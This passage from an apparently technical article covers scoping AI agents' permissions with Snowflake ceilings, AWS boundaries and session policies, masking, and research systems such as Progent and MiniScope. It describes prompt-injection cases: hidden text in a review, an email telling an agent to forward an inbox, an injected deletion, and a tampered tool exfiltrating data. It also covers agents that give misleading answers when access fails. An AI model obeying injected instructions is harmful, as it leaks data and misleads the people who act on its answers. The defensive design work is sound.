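Unlike Snowflake's ceiling, a boundary always applies, so if an agent borrows a developer's role, a boundary tight enough for the agent would also hinder the developer. AWS therefore suggests separate roles for agents, which Snowflake's ceiling is meant to avoid. A company can get closer to Snowflake's behaviour by using the marker that AWS adds to requests from the agent servers it manages. In an example from AWS, a policy lets the user read stored files and denies deletion only when the request carries the marker. The denial does not apply to agents that call AWS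 directly.

Rules like this need checking when the service changes. Customers could once block an AWS-managed agent server by denying permission to use the server itself. AWS has since dropped those permissions, and according to its troubleshooting guide, denials written for them no longer have any effect. A company still relying on one would not be blocking the server.

The intersection rule also has an exception at AWS, where the owner of a resource can attach a policy to it that grants access the boundary doesn't mention. In another of AWS's examples, an administrator gives a new user named Nikhil a boundary that explicitly denies access to a storage area for logs and doesn't mention the service that stores passwords and other secrets. If the policy on one of the secrets names Nikhil as a permitted reader, he can read it even though his boundary doesn't allow it. He still can't write to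 the log area, even if its policy says he may, because an explicit denial always overrides a permission.

The exception is narrower for roles, which agents usually run under. The boundary limits what a resource policy can grant to the role, but not what it can grant to a particular session of that role. The administrator should explicitly deny access to anything an agent must never reach, not just leave it off the list.

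| | Snowflake's ceiling, set by an administrator | AWS permissions boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches to | The account or a user | A user or role |
| In force | While Snowflake detects an agent | Always, though single rules can depend on the agent marker |
| Operations it doesn't mention | No access, apart from computing clusters | No access, apart from some grants made on the resource itself |

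### Masking columns inside the ceiling

A ceiling applies to whole tables, but a table the agent needs may include a column it doesn't need. For example, the agent has to read the retailer's orders table to count shoe sales, but it has no use for the customers' email addresses in that table.

A masking policy like the earlier one for social security numbers can hide email addresses from agents alone. The administrator attaches it to the email column, and it returns asterisks whenever an agent is active. Kawabata combined a policy of this kind with the production ceiling. Through CoCo, the mask hid the part of each address before the @ sign, and the ceiling blocked an attempt to add a row. From a worksheet, the same user saw full addresses. Both controls were needed because the mask would not have stopped the write and the ceiling would not have hidden the addresses.

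Masking columns one at a time is slow. Snowflake's *Attribute-based access control (ABAC) using tag-based policies* describes a faster method, in which an administrator attaches the masking policy to a tag and the tag to a schema. Snowflake then masks every column in that schema whose data type matches the policy. This would suit a schema of pay and health records, but it would work badly in the sales schema, because a policy for text would hide product names along with the email addresses.

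Masks also depend on the same detection as ceilings, so the analyst's home-made script would get every address unmasked. Masks can also be lost when a table is rebuilt. Many companies use dbt, a tool that rebuilds tables on a schedule by replacing the old ones. Classmethod found that tags and aggregation policies attached directly to a table disappear when dbt recreates it, so it reapplied them automatically after each rebuild. If the retailer rebuilds its orders table every night, someone should check each morning that the email addresses are still masked.

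### The cost of many narrow roles

The usual complaint about narrow roles is that there are soon too many of them. If the retailer had 6 agents and 4 groups of callers, and each group needed different access from each agent, it could need 6 × 4 = 24 roles, and somebody would have to review all of them every quarter.

Ceilings are supposed to avoid this multiplication. The 4 groups keep their existing roles, each agent gets one ceiling, and the system works out the 24 combinations by intersecting the roles with the ceilings. AWS comes close to this, since a developer who controls the agent's code can have it use one role and attach a different session policy (a ceiling for a single session) for each tool. Snowflake's *Manage data protection policies in Snowsight* makes a similar case for masking and row filters, which control what each role sees without creating more roles or views.

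In Snowflake the reduction in excess access is smaller, because an administrator attaches a session policy to a user or an account, not to an agent. An analyst who uses two agents has one ceiling for both. Suppose the retailer adds a stock agent that needs 15 tables, 5 of which the sales agent also uses. The analyst's ceiling has to allow 12 + 15 − 5 = 22 tables, so the sales agent has access to 10 it doesn't need and the stock agent to 7. Both are far below 328, but the excess grows with every agent the analyst uses. An application can avoid this by attaching its own ceiling to an access token, but that takes more programming.

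More pieces also make it harder to spot permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as reading documents and sending email in Muruaga's example. Microsoft recommends tools that analyse permissions in aggregate. An administrator can hardly work out the combined permissions by reading lists of grants when roles are added together, ceilings are intersected and masks are applied on top.

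### Blocked work

Narrow roles can also stop people from getting answers to legitimate questions. The retailer chose its 12 tables from questions people had already asked, so if somebody asks in November whether a delivery strike hurt sales, the agent may not have access to the data it needs.

A missing permission shows up as an error. The error messages Kawabata received identified the ceiling, the missing permission and the table, so an administrator could quickly add a permission the agent needed. AWS therefore suggests starting with restrictive policies and relaxing them as the agent's needs become clear.

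This argument is less convincing for agents than for people. An analyst who meets an error stops and asks for access, but an agent may carry on and give a misleading answer based only on the data it can read. A scheduled run may fail overnight, with no one to ask until the report is due. And if an administrator answers every error with another grant, the role will slowly regain the privileges of ANALYST. Some of these problems call for permissions that last only as long as one task.

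The retailer can benefit even from an imperfect list. If nobody can agree on the 12 tables, it could start by excluding only the 9 with pay or health data. That would remove 76% of ANALYST's weighted blast radius for reads and block almost no questions about shoes. Snowflake's ceilings list what they allow and can't list data to exclude, so the retailer would first have to move the 9 tables to their own schema and then allow the others.

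### Misuse and bad answers within scope

A well-fitted role doesn't control how the agent uses the permissions it has, and this is the hardest objection to answer. AWS gives the example of a tool, tampered with by an attacker, that reads sensitive files and sends them out using only the agent's existing permissions. With SALES_AGENT, such a tool could still take all 12 sales tables, including prices and promotions that a competitor would pay well for.

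Limits on export volume help with part of this. Snowflake's *Data movement policies* describes rules that set a row budget for each type of export and can allow an export, allow it with an alert, or block it. A budget of 10,000 rows would stop someone from copying a million orders, but not from exporting a single row with the date and discount of the next big promotion. The rules also cover only the types of export that Snowflake supports, and only data that the retailer has tagged.

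For agents that change things, Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and a further approval before actions such as deletion or export. The retailer's agent only reads, but it can still cause harm because people act on its answers. Suppose a competitor posts a review with hidden text telling the agent to report that returns of a popular shoe have doubled. The agent repeats the claim, and a buyer cancels the next order. The agent read only tables it needed, so no ceiling or mask would have prevented this, and the access log would contain only permitted queries. Somebody would have to compare the answer with the returns table to catch the error.

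## Granting permissions for each task

The retailer's SALES_AGENT role covers 12 tables because the agent answers many kinds of question, but hardly any single question needs all 12. Two examples show the gap:

| Question | Tables it needs | Tables in the role it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Which shoes sold best in March? | Orders, products, calendar | 9 |
| Why do customers return boots to the Leeds store? | Orders, products, stores, returns, return reasons | 7 |

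With N(*w*) again standing for the privileges that task *w* needs, a fixed role for tasks *w*₁ to *w*ₙ has to satisfy:

P(role) ⊇ N(*w*₁) ∪ N(*w*₂) ∪ … ∪ N(*w*ₙ)

The symbol ⊇ means that the role contains everything to the right of it. Even a role built for only these two questions would need 6 tables, 3 more than the March question requires. Adding another kind of question can enlarge the role but never shrink it. Neither question needs the reviews table, so an agent restricted to the tables for its current task couldn't pick up a hostile instruction from a review while answering either one.

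Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured the difference on invented office tasks from six departments. Each task needs some of 15 permissions, weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk. Compared with giving an agent all 15, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs raised the reduction to 84.4%. That figure overstates the benefit because it includes permissions the model removed by mistake. Noyan's list also has a single permission for reading databases, so the scheme could stop an agent from sending email but couldn't limit it to 3 tables instead of 12.

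### Permissions that expire

A company can narrow an agent's access for one task without creating another role. On AWS, the agent's program requests a temporary credential under an existing role and attaches a session policy. According to AWS, this policy can restrict the role's permissions for that credential but never expand them.

Suppose the retailer runs its sales agent on AWS and keeps a copy of the 12 tables there, each in its own storage folder. The program's request for the question about March might look like this:

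```python
sts.assume_role(
    RoleArn='arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/SalesAgent',
    RoleSessionName='march-best-sellers',
    Policy=read_orders_products_calendar,
    DurationSeconds=900
)
```

The role allows 12 folders, the session policy allows 3, and the credential lasts 900 seconds.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The program requests the credential | AWS issues it |
| 9:01 | The agent reads the March orders | Runs |
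| 9:02 | The agent tries to read the reviews | Fails, because the session policy leaves them out |
| 9:04 | The agent answers the analyst | The credential still works |
| 9:15 | The credential expires | Any later request with it fails |

Anyone who had stolen the credential could still read the three folders for 11 minutes after the answer. AWS recommends that credentials last 15 to 60 minutes, so they normally outlast short tasks.

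Ordinary code that the model can't control has to make this request. If the model could request credentials, a prompt injection could make it request them without a session policy, and the agent would regain access to all 12 folders.

Some tasks need more than the agent's usual access. For these, Microsoft recommends adding permissions to the agent's minimal role when a workflow needs them and removing them when it finishes. Security engineers call this just-in-time elevation. For example, a stock agent that reads prices all day might receive a ten-minute permission to correct one after a manager approves. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice. In the earlier example, an end date in August would have removed SALES_AGENT's access to the 15 tables added for a delivery trial.

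A credential's expiry doesn't undo what the agent did with it. An approval can also become outdated before the credential expires. If head office changes a price at 9:05, an agent with permission until 9:10 could overwrite the new price with the correction a manager approved at 9:00. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies cases like this, in which an agent makes a lasting change based on evidence that was valid only earlier in the run.

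Somebody also has to decide which three tables the question about March requires. The retailer could prepare lists of tables for its most common questions, but people can ask an agent almost anything. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that no developer writes an access policy for an unanticipated request. That leaves the decision to the user, who may know nothing about security.

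### Progent: a model writes the rules and a program checks them

In *Progent* (2025, revised May 2026), Shi, He and colleagues have a language model write the policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and the conditions its inputs must meet. Before any tool runs, a conventional program outside the model checks the call against the rules and blocks it unless a rule allows it.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

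1. From the request alone, the policy-writing model allows a search for that email and nothing else.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the account and sending Slack messages. These add permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns that the account name is "alice". The model tightens the Slack rule to allow that recipient only, and the change takes effect without approval.
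4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries, the program blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. If the hidden text also fools the policy-writing model, the new rule it proposes would add a permission and need approval.

The system therefore has to tell reliably whether a change adds anything. Write A(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ counts as a narrowing if and only if:

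A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

A change is an expansion if it gives the agent any permission it doesn't already have. A solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied, determines whether a change is an expansion, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can stay the same or shrink but never grow.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted prompt injections, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

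In these tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore show that attackers seldom fooled the policy-writing model, but they are little evidence of how well the approval step works. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote from the user's request. Without any updates, that policy cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-minded person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

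The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence for the retailer than it looks. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the test mostly covered actions such as sending money. The retailer's agent only reads, and the main danger is that it reads the wrong thing. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. A false review about shoe returns would get past Progent for the same reason.

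### MiniScope: permissions calculated from the agent's plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the policy. They start from OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already let users grant to other programs. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. With *x*ᵥ equal to 1 if the solver picks scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, the problem is:

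Minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ, provided that the chosen scopes cover every operation in the plan.

Picking the smallest scope for each operation separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for the whole task. Suppose a task needs to read orders and returns, and the retailer offers three bundles: orders with reviews, returns with prices, and orders with returns and stores. Picking the smallest bundle for each read grants access to four tables, while the third bundle covers both reads with three.

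The user then sees the result and can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or always. After that, a checker outside the model compares every call with what the user approved. The checker also keeps the user's real credentials, so the agent never has them and can't bypass the checker.

Since the agent writes the plan, a prompt injection can still influence which permissions it requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. An attentive user will notice that a reply shouldn't require deleting anything. In the example, the task is aborted, which protects the user but also stops the reply from being sent.

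Zhu and colleagues tested the December 2025 version of MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Commercial language models asked to choose the scopes instead found the smallest sufficient set for 70% to 83% of requests, and open-weight models for 20% to 34%. Using the solver, the researchers also found that six real connections between chatbots and other services requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, had scopes covering 50 operations, while its advertised functions needed scopes covering 32. The evaluation didn't measure how many attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agents finished, so it can't show whether MiniScope protects users better than Progent.

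Which set of permissions counts as the least also depends on how they are weighted. Counting operations treats a deletion like a read unless somebody changes the weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. One scope might allow access to every table for a single region, while another allows access to a single table for every region. If either is enough for a task, neither is clearly the lesser privilege, and somebody has to decide whether limiting tables or limiting regions matters more.

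### Whether a model can write its own permissions

Progent depends on a model to write a good policy, and Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested that ability directly. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. Before starting, a model reads the instruction, inspects the environment and lists which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Automatic tests then check whether the listed permissions are enough to finish the work and whether an attack succeeds under them. (A different benchmark in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) has the same name.)

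The leading models often made both kinds of error: they left out permissions the work required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Telling such a model to be stricter would make the omissions worse, and telling it to be more generous would add to the excess. The models made these errors even though, as Parkinson and colleagues note, they were instructed to follow least privilege throughout AuthBench. More time to reason only made each model more consistent in its own habit, which for some was granting too much and for others too little.

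Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the decision into two steps. The model first simulates carrying out the task and lists everything it would access, then checks each entry critically. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% on models that tended to grant too few permissions, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

These results seem to conflict with Progent's, where GPT-4o wrote policies that stopped nearly all attacks without greatly reducing the number of tasks completed. The tasks probably explain the difference. It is usually clear from an AgentDojo request which few tools the agent needs, but a coding task can depend on a settings file that nobody mentions, and the model has to foresee that before it has run anything. The retailer's agent falls in between, because the question about March plainly requires orders, but only someone who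 knows the warehouse would think of the calendar table.

Newer models will probably write better permission lists than the models in these tests did. For now, a model's list is a useful draft, but a company also needs a limit on the agent's access that applies even when the list is wrong.

### Blocked work and routine approvals

In Noyan's test, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, the figures were 11% and 42%. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it grants should be necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions. If the retailer's analysts asked 200 questions a day, a rate of 11% would mean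 that 22 of them failed or waited for approval.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. A policy that suits one model may therefore not suit its replacement.

Granting too much access is harder to notice than granting too little, because the agent can keep working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request can be unclear about what it covers, and that a manipulated prompt can request more than the user intended. It recommends judging authorization systems by their wrongful refusals and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

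The usual remedy for both errors is to ask a person for approval, but that person may not look closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who has clicked "allow" 13 times in a row is unlikely to study the next request carefully.

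MiniScope reduces the number of prompts by grouping operations. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests required confirmation, depending on the type of user. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to answer only the first few prompts. After that, the agent had standing rather than temporary permission for everything it was likely to request, so MiniScope no longer limited it to its current task.

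An always-on agent may have nobody to ask for approval. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which is a light burden for a person working alongside the agent. The always-on agent in the earlier example ran 2,000 queries a day. If each query led to one update, 6% would be 120 approvals a day, or one every 12 minutes around the clock.

At three in the morning, the retailer could have the system refuse every expansion of the agent's permissions, approve every one, or hold the task until someone arrives. Refusing is safest, but the agent's report may be incomplete. Progent also lets a company approve expansions automatically for chosen tools, such as those that read only trusted local data, and leave the rest to a person. For an unattended run, the company has to decide in advance which permissions the agent may add, which is much the same work as designing a role.

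### When a fixed role is the better choice

A fixed narrow role is better when the tasks are predictable, the run is unattended and the permissions can do little harm. For example, a nightly sales summary that always reads the same five tables needs a role that can read only those tables. Having a model work out the list again every night would add no benefit, and the model might get it wrong.

The retailer's sales agent is close to this case. With the earlier harm weights, replacing ANALYST with SALES_AGENT cut the weighted blast radius for reads from 11.91 to 0.12. Limiting the agent to three tables for the question about March would cut it further, to 0.03. Task-by-task permissions would therefore account for less than 1% of the total reduction, and they would wrongly block some questions.

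AWS explains that a company using an off-the-shelf coding assistant can't make the assistant attach session policies as it runs, so the company has to give it a narrow role beforehand.

Temporary permissions are more useful when the agent rarely needs a dangerous one. Suppose the stock agent deletes discontinued products once a month, which takes a few minutes. A fixed role would let it delete products throughout the month's roughly 730 hours, while a 15-minute grant would cover only 0.03% of that time, and a manager could approve it on the day. The retailer can still use a fixed role to limit any permissions a model writes, as Noyan does for each department. If the model then misjudged a question about shoes, it could at most give the agent access to all 12 sales tables.
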